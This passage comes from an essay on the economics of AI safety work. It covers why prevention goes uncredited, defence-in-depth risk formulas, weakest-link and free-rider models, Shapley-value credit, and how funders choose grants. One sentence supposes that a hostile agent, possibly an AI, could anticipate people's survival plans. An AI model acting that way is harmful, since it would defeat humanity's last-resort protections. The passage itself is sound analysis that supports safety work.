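First-person accounts are easier to find, but they come from people who chose to speak, often as they were leaving. Their complaints are not always about credit. When Jan Leike resigned in 2024 as co-leader of OpenAI's team on controlling superintelligent AI, he wrote that the team had struggled to get computing power and that safety had come second to new products. This is one person's account of a dispute with an employer, but it resembles the capability trap more than social loafing, because he complained that the work lacked resources, not that nobody would notice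 its success.

The problem probably also differs between jobs. Someone who attacks a filter to find its weaknesses may succeed within hours and see the developer fix the fault. Someone who runs a monitor can count the alerts. Someone who removes flawed training tasks, or who persuades a government to require better security, may never learn of an incident their work prevented. If invisible success does weaken motivation in AI safety, the effect should be strongest in the last two jobs, and a survey that averaged over all four could miss it.

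Many people can probably manage without personal credit. Pilots run through their checklists on every flight without expecting thanks for preventing a crash. Professional norms of this kind reward doing the work properly, which colleagues can see even when they can't tell whether it prevented a disaster. A shared purpose can also help, since people loaf less in groups they care about.

Others may rely on expected value, as in Parfit's argument about small chances of preventing something enormous. But people can accept this argument without feeling motivated by it every day for ten years, and none of the studies described here tested whether it sustains motivation. It also does little to reassure people who doubt that their work reduces the risk at all. They need better evidence about the safeguard rather than more encouragement.

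There is stronger evidence that invisible success affects budgets and promotions than that it makes committed people work less. Voters and managers are removed from the work and have many other demands on their attention, while the engineers in the case studies usually knew which problems needed fixing. But people whose projects keep losing staff and money may eventually give up.

### The cost of making credit visible

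Giving people more visible credit can make prevention worse if it rewards the wrong thing. The factories that Repenning and Sterman studied had plenty of visible measures. Some team leaders kept a production line running while a fifth of its output was defective, because stopping to fix the fault would have made them miss the day's target. Engineers at another company called their weekly progress meeting the "liars' club" because everyone hid defects, hoping someone else would have to admit to a problem first.

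An AI company could create similar incentives by rewarding each team for the number of attacks it blocks. Since that number depends on which layer comes first, teams would have a reason to argue about the order and little reason to work on attacks that get past every layer. The people who made the model less useful to attackers might get no credit, because some attacks would never begin and so wouldn't be counted.

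Researchers face a similar temptation, because a better score on a well-known jailbreak test is easy to publish and to list on a job application. Finding out that two safeguards share a weakness may be more useful, but it lowers estimates of how safe the system is and may embarrass the people who built it. If employers reward only good scores, researchers are likely to choose work that produces them.

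It is safer to reward work that a reviewer can check before any disaster, much as nuclear plants test their emergency generators every month. A company could credit a team for finding a fault in its own safeguard, repairing it on time, or passing a surprise test designed by another team. Teams can game these measures too, particularly if the company keeps repeating the same few tests. But teams can earn credit without an attack taking place, and they benefit from looking for weaknesses and reporting them.

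## How do funders choose when impact cannot be traced?

A funder that wants to prevent an AI catastrophe will probably never be able to identify a disaster that its grants stopped. But to choose its next grant, it only needs to estimate how much the money would lower the risk, which it can do without settling who deserves credit for past safety.

### Halving the risk

Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg (2020), in *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction*, propose a rule for dividing money between three layers of defence. Prevention stops a catastrophe from starting, response stops it from becoming global, and resilience lets enough people survive and rebuild. The chance that a particular risk causes extinction is:

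p = c × g × e

Here c is the chance that the risk causes a catastrophe, g is the chance that the catastrophe then becomes global, and e is the chance that a global catastrophe ends in extinction. Halving any one of these chances also halves p, so a funder should ask which one its money could halve the most times.

Suppose c, g and e are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, which makes p 0.01. Improving prevention enough to cut c by 0.05 lowers p by 0.005, five times the 0.001 gained by cutting e by 0.05. A funder who compared the two improvements in percentage points would wrongly rate them as equally good.

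Whether the rule favours spreading money across all the layers depends on how quickly each layer becomes more expensive to improve. The costs in this table are invented.

| Layer | First halving | Second halving | Third halving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention | $1 million | $2 million | $4 million |
| Response | $3 million | $6 million | $12 million |
| Resilience | $4 million | $8 million | $16 million |

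A funder with $3 million does best to halve c twice and spend nothing on the other layers, which cuts the risk to a quarter of its original level. With $14 million, the best choice is to halve c three times and g and e once each, which cuts it to one thirty-second. For this reason, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues favour spreading a large budget across the layers, but they accept that a small one may be better spent on a single layer.

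Some layers are hardly worth funding. If a large asteroid hits the Earth, the damage will almost certainly be global, so money for response would achieve little. For AI, resilience may be the difficult layer. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues point out that an agent, possibly a machine, trying to reach everyone might anticipate people's survival plans. In that case e would be close to 1 and hard to reduce, and prevention and response would deserve most of the money.

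The rule's main weakness is that improving one layer can change how well the next one performs. Suppose 100 threats arise, ten get past prevention, and two of those get past response. A grant then improves prevention so that only five get past. If response would have stopped the five that prevention now stops, two threats still get past both layers. The grant has halved c, but g has doubled and the risk is the same. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out interactions between layers and between risks. They also do not say how to divide money between different risks.

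Another objection is that earlier layers may warrant more money than the rule gives them, because they also prevent disasters short of extinction. Suppose a local catastrophe kills 10 million people, a global one kills 1 billion, and extinction kills 8 billion. With the probabilities above, halving c would prevent 45.4 million expected deaths, halving g 44.9 million, and halving e only 35 million. The difference almost disappears for someone who thinks extinction is far worse than the deaths involved, because extinction would also prevent every future generation from existing. The strength of the objection therefore depends mostly on what the funder wants the money to achieve. A government with a duty to its present citizens has good reason to spend more on prevention than the rule suggests.

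Some grants affect several layers at once. Wars and bad global governance can weaken prevention, response and resilience together, and Cotton-Barratt and colleagues recommend spending to improve these underlying conditions too. A grant that reduced c, g and e by 10 per cent each would cut the total risk by 27 per cent, but an evaluator who looked at just one layer would see only a 10 per cent reduction.

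### Why everyone waits for someone else

Protection against a global catastrophe is a public good because nobody can be excluded from it and one person's protection does not reduce another's. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) explains that companies and states may spend too little on safety because they pay the full cost of a safeguard but share the benefit with everyone. Each can also free-ride by relying on what others spend.

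How serious this is depends on how people's efforts combine. Hirshleifer (1983), in *From weakest-link to best-shot*, distinguished three cases:

- Summation: everyone's efforts add up. If developers pool reports of attacks, for instance, each report makes the shared record more useful.
- Weakest link: only the smallest effort counts. If several developers hold equally dangerous models, thieves will go to the one with the worst security.
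- Best shot: only the largest effort counts. If one laboratory finds and publishes a reliable way to align AI, the failed attempts elsewhere no longer matter.

Varian, in *System Reliability and Free Riding*, worked out who would do the work in each case. In his model, each party gains a value v if the shared system works, pays a cost c for each unit of effort, and keeps adding effort until the next unit is no longer worth its cost. Suppose the chance of failure is exp(−x), which means that each extra unit of effort x cuts it by about 63 per cent. A party that considers only its own interests will then stop when:

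Chance of failure = c / v

If five identical developers each gain 10 from a working system and pay 1 per unit of effort, the results are as follows.

| How efforts combine | Chance of failure if each developer looks after itself | Chance of failure if they do what is best for all five |
|---|---|---|
| Summation | 10% | 2% |
| Best shot | 10% | 2% |
| Weakest link | 10% at best | 10% |

In the summation and best-shot cases, a developer has no reason to push the risk below 10 per cent, even though that would benefit the other four. In the weakest-link case, nobody can free-ride, because the level of safety depends on the least effort anyone makes. But the outcome could be much worse than 10 per cent if each developer expects the others to do little, since extra effort by one developer then achieves nothing.

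The weakest-link case also gets worse when developers differ. If one of the five gains only 4 from a working system, it will stop at a 25 per cent chance of failure, and the other four can't make up for it. Varian found that if costs vary, adding more parties tends to make a system more reliable in the summation case and less reliable in the weakest-link case.

Hirshleifer concluded that free riding does the most damage in the best-shot case, but in Varian's model it does equal damage in the best-shot and summation cases. Experiments favour Hirshleifer's ranking. In *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989) found the least free riding in weakest-link games and the most in best-shot games. They also noted that people free-ride far less than traditional theory predicts, so the 10 per cent in the table may be too pessimistic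 for people who care about more than their own payoff.

These models matter to a funder because a grant can change what other people spend. In the summation case, Varian's equations imply that if a donor pays for part of a developer's safety work, the developer will cut its own effort by the same amount, so total effort rises only once the donor pays for more than the developer would have done alone. In the weakest-link case, improving security at the best-protected laboratory also changes nothing, because the thieves will go elsewhere. The donor's money would do more at the worst-protected laboratory, if that laboratory does not cut its own security budget in response.

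More people working on the same safeguard can make it weaker. *Redundancy and Reliability* (Cheng, 2005) showed that adding redundancy can make a system less reliable because of free riding. For example, one person checking alerts might miss 5 per cent of the serious ones. If two people each relax because the other is also checking, and each independently misses 30 per cent, together they will miss 9 per cent.

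### Can rules replace goodwill?

The right liability rule depends on how the parties' efforts combine. When safety depends on the sum of their efforts, Varian recommends that the party able to reduce the risk most cheaply pay a fine equal to what a failure would cost everyone else. When safety depends on the weakest effort, a court or regulator should set a standard of care and hold liable only those who fall below it. A minimum standard for protecting model weights would apply this second rule. A fine after a catastrophe might be impossible to collect, so a regulator would have to enforce the standard beforehand.

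*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work* (2025) argues that a mandate could raise the AI industry's profits by forcing developers to take care, because one careless developer could devastate the whole industry, much as the accident at Three Mile Island damaged public trust in nuclear power. It also warns that good intentions are not enough. If ten well-meaning developers each have an independent 5 per cent chance of wrongly judging a dangerous model safe, there is a 40 per cent chance that at least one will release it.

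States face the same problem with fewer ways to enforce a solution. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that a country could sign a safety agreement and secretly continue development through classified programmes. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026), a review of research on AI safety and AI ethics, found wide agreement that competition undermines precautions, but disagreement about whether cooperation can be made credible and enforceable. However, the economic analysis in *Transnational Public Goods* (2001) shows that in milder versions of the weakest-link and best-shot cases, well-designed institutions can increase cooperation between states even without outside enforcement.

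Some states may pay without any agreement. Blomquist and colleagues use the economist Mancur Olson's term "privileged group" for those that gain enough from a public good to provide it whatever others do. Britain may be an example, since developers and governments elsewhere can use the findings that AISI publishes without contributing to its budget. But Blomquist and colleagues warn that treating AI safety as everybody's responsibility could take pressure off the few companies and states that create most of the danger, and that a company might invest less in safety research if it had to share the results and still pay the whole cost. Some safety research also makes models more capable, so states may refuse to share it with rivals.

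### Donors who claim the same result

When several donors pay for one result, each may truthfully say that it would not have happened without them. *Shapley values* (Sempere, 2019) gives an example in which Alice and Bob have $1,000 each. They can jointly fund a $2,000 project that does 15 units of good, or each can fund a separate $1,000 project that does 10. If they choose the joint project, each can claim all 15 units, although the project does only 15 in total. Philanthropists call the amount each donor can claim in this way counterfactual impact, and it is the same as the donor's removal value.

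Double counting can also lead donors to choose the wrong projects. Donors who want to claim as much good as possible will prefer the joint project, where each can claim all 15 units, to separate projects, where each can claim only 10, even though the separate projects do 20 units of good in total. The Shapley value averages what each donor adds over every order in which the donors could join. It gives each donor credit for 7.5 units from the joint project and 10 from a separate one, so donors who followed it would choose the separate projects.

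The same problem makes shared projects look cheaper than they are. In another of Sempere's examples, saving a life takes four parties, such as a charity, an evaluator, someone who publicises the charity's work, and a donor. If all four are necessary and each spends $5,000, each can claim to have saved a life for $5,000, but saving another life the same way would cost $20,000. AI safeguards often need a researcher, a funder, a developer and perhaps a regulator, so a funder that counts only its own spending may underestimate their cost several times over.

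Parfit's objection to counting by shares applies here too. Suppose Bob has already given his $1,000 to the joint project and cannot get it back. If Alice joins him, the project does 15 units of good. If she funds a separate project instead, the total is 10. Her Shapley value is 7.5 for the joint project and 10 for the separate one, so comparing only these values would lead her to the worse choice.

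Defenders of the Shapley value can answer that Bob should not be a player in the calculation, since he has no decision left to make. With Alice as the only player, her Shapley value equals her counterfactual impact, and both are higher for the joint project. That answer works, but the donor must first decide whose choices are still open.

*Cooperative or Competitive Altruism, and Antisocial Counterfactuals*, an essay on an effective altruism forum, argues that large funders often get this wrong by treating other funders' decisions as fixed. Its example is GiveWell, a charity evaluator that considered whether its donations would lead the Global Fund, a major funder of malaria programmes, to spend less. If funders adjust to one another year after year, none of their decisions is fixed, and a funder that holds back so that others will pay is behaving like the free riders in Varian's model.

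The essay also discusses developing three COVID-19 vaccines at once. Suppose each project costs $1 billion and has an independent 50 per cent chance of success, and the first working vaccine is worth $3 billion.

| Projects | Chance that at least one succeeds | Expected benefit | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 50% | $1.5 billion | $1 billion | $0.5 billion |
| Two | 75% | $2.25 billion | $2 billion | $0.25 billion |
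| Three | 87.5% | $2.625 billion | $3 billion | −$0.375 billion |

A team that expects the other two to go ahead has a 12.5 per cent chance of being the only one to succeed. That chance is worth $0.375 billion, so the team will not spend $1 billion on it. If all three teams reason like this, nobody develops a vaccine. The essay recommends the Shapley value as the remedy, but with three projects, each team's share of the expected benefit is $0.875 billion, which is still less than its cost, so all three would again drop out.

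The best plan is to fund exactly one project, and the teams can find it by talking to one another. A commenter on the essay made this point with different numbers, a benefit of 8 and a cost of 2. With those numbers, each team's Shapley value is positive, so all three would go ahead for a net benefit of 1, although one or two projects would have produced 2. Another commenter replied that a positive value means only that a project is better than doing nothing, and that each team should also compare the project with other uses of its money.

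In philanthropy too, Shapley values depend on how the parties are grouped. Sempere imagines a charity that spends $100,000 on reminders and persuades another 500,000 people to use a government's vaccination service. If the government counts as one party, the charity's Shapley value is 250,000 vaccinations, at $0.40 each. If the government counts as ten necessary agencies, the value falls to about 45,000 vaccinations, at $2.20 each. The charity looks more cost-effective than the government in both cases, but a funder comparing it with another charity at $1 per vaccination would choose it in the first case and the other charity in the second.

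Funders of AI safety mostly want the same outcome, so they should plan together where they can. A funder that can't coordinate should estimate the difference its grant would make, allowing for how other funders are likely to respond.

### Checking the story instead of the size

Evaluators of foreign aid have a similar problem, because a government, several donors and a change in the economy may all affect the same outcome. They can use contribution analysis, a method developed by the Canadian evaluator John Mayne, to judge whether a programme plausibly contributed to a result without estimating how much.

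The evaluator first writes down how the programme was supposed to work, step by step, including the assumptions behind each step and what else could explain the result. The evaluator then collects evidence on each step and writes an account of what the programme contributed. Finally, the evaluator looks for the weakest parts of that account, gathers more evidence on them, and revises the account.

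Suppose a funder pays a group to design a test for hidden weaknesses shared by two filters. The funder hopes that the group publishes the test, a developer uses it, the test reveals a weakness, the developer fixes it, and fewer attacks get past both filters. An evaluator can check each step. But if the developer was already fixing the weakness when the test came out, the grant probably contributed little, even if the test was good.

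Contribution analysis can't check the final link in the chain, from fewer successful attacks in tests to a lower chance of catastrophe. It also doesn't measure how much a grant contributed, so a funder can't use it to judge which of two useful grants did more. A skilled writer can make almost any grant sound important, particularly if the evaluator depends on the funded group for information. The method works best when the funder writes down the expected chain before making the grant and asks someone independent to look for evidence against it.

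### What AI safety funders do now

Coefficient Giving, the funder formerly called Open Philanthropy, divides its AI work by type of activity. My Research Connect's *Coefficient Giving Navigating Transformative AI Fund* lists technical safety research, governance and policy, and capacity building. In a call for proposals on AI and global health, Coefficient Giving refers proposals on extinction-level threats to the same fund.

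Coefficient Giving has recently changed how it looks for governance projects. Its open call for AI governance proposals asked for short expressions of interest in six areas, according to a copy on Longterm Wiki. The call closed on 25 January 2026. In a notice reproduced by Granted AI, a site that lists grants, Coefficient Giving said it expected to keep increasing its governance funding in 2026 but would spend more staff time identifying and filling critical gaps itself.

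EA Funds, a grant-maker associated with effective altruism, is taking the opposite approach with its new Transformative AI Fund. It accepts applications from anyone at any time, because it expects many of its best grants to go to projects it would not have thought to ask for. It also favours small, early grants, reasoning that organisations take time to build and that large funders can support established ones only if somebody paid for them to start. It cites an argument that the next 12 to 18 months will have a disproportionate effect on how large the field becomes.

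The two approaches suit different problems. A funder looking for gaps is more likely to find the weakest link, such as a developer with poor security that would never apply for a grant. Open applications are better for finding a best shot, since nobody knows in advance who will have the decisive idea. They also make it easier to fund ideas that the funder's own staff underrate. But small grants are a poor way to fix a weakest link if the repair costs more than any one grant can cover.

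Another funder, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, has asked several recommenders to each estimate how much good every additional sum would do at each applicant. Software then uses their estimates to divide the money. This suits a funder's decision better than a single score for each applicant, because a group may make excellent use of its first $100,000 and have little use for another $1 million. The estimates are still judgements, though, and the software can't correct a mistake that all the recommenders share.

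In retroactive funding, a funder promises to pay for work if it later proves useful, and the people who do the work, or investors, bear the cost until then. This could suit a testing tool, since the funder can see how many developers adopted it, but it is a poor way to fund the prevention of rare disasters. A useful layer, like layer C in the earlier example, may seldom be the only one that would have stopped an attack, so a prize for decisive successes would usually pay its builders nothing. Retroactive funding can also encourage recklessness, because people running a project that might do great harm can win a prize if it helps but won't have to pay for the damage if it doesn't.

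It is unclear whether funders of AI safety favour work that is easy to measure. EA Funds reports that Coefficient Giving raised its 2026 support for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and GiveWell is known for choosing charities with strong evidence of cost-effectiveness. That decision concerned global health, so it shows little about how Coefficient Giving chooses between measurable and unmeasurable projects in AI safety. Coefficient Giving also described the increase as a one-off and explained it by expected growth in future funding.

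Funders still have an incentive to favour measurable work. An applicant who builds a filter can promise to halve the number of successful attacks, while one who wants to improve cooperation between rival developers may have no number to offer. By the halving rule, the cooperation project could be worth more if it improved every layer a little. A funder that required a measured result from each grant would probably reject it, and could not then find out whether that was a mistake.
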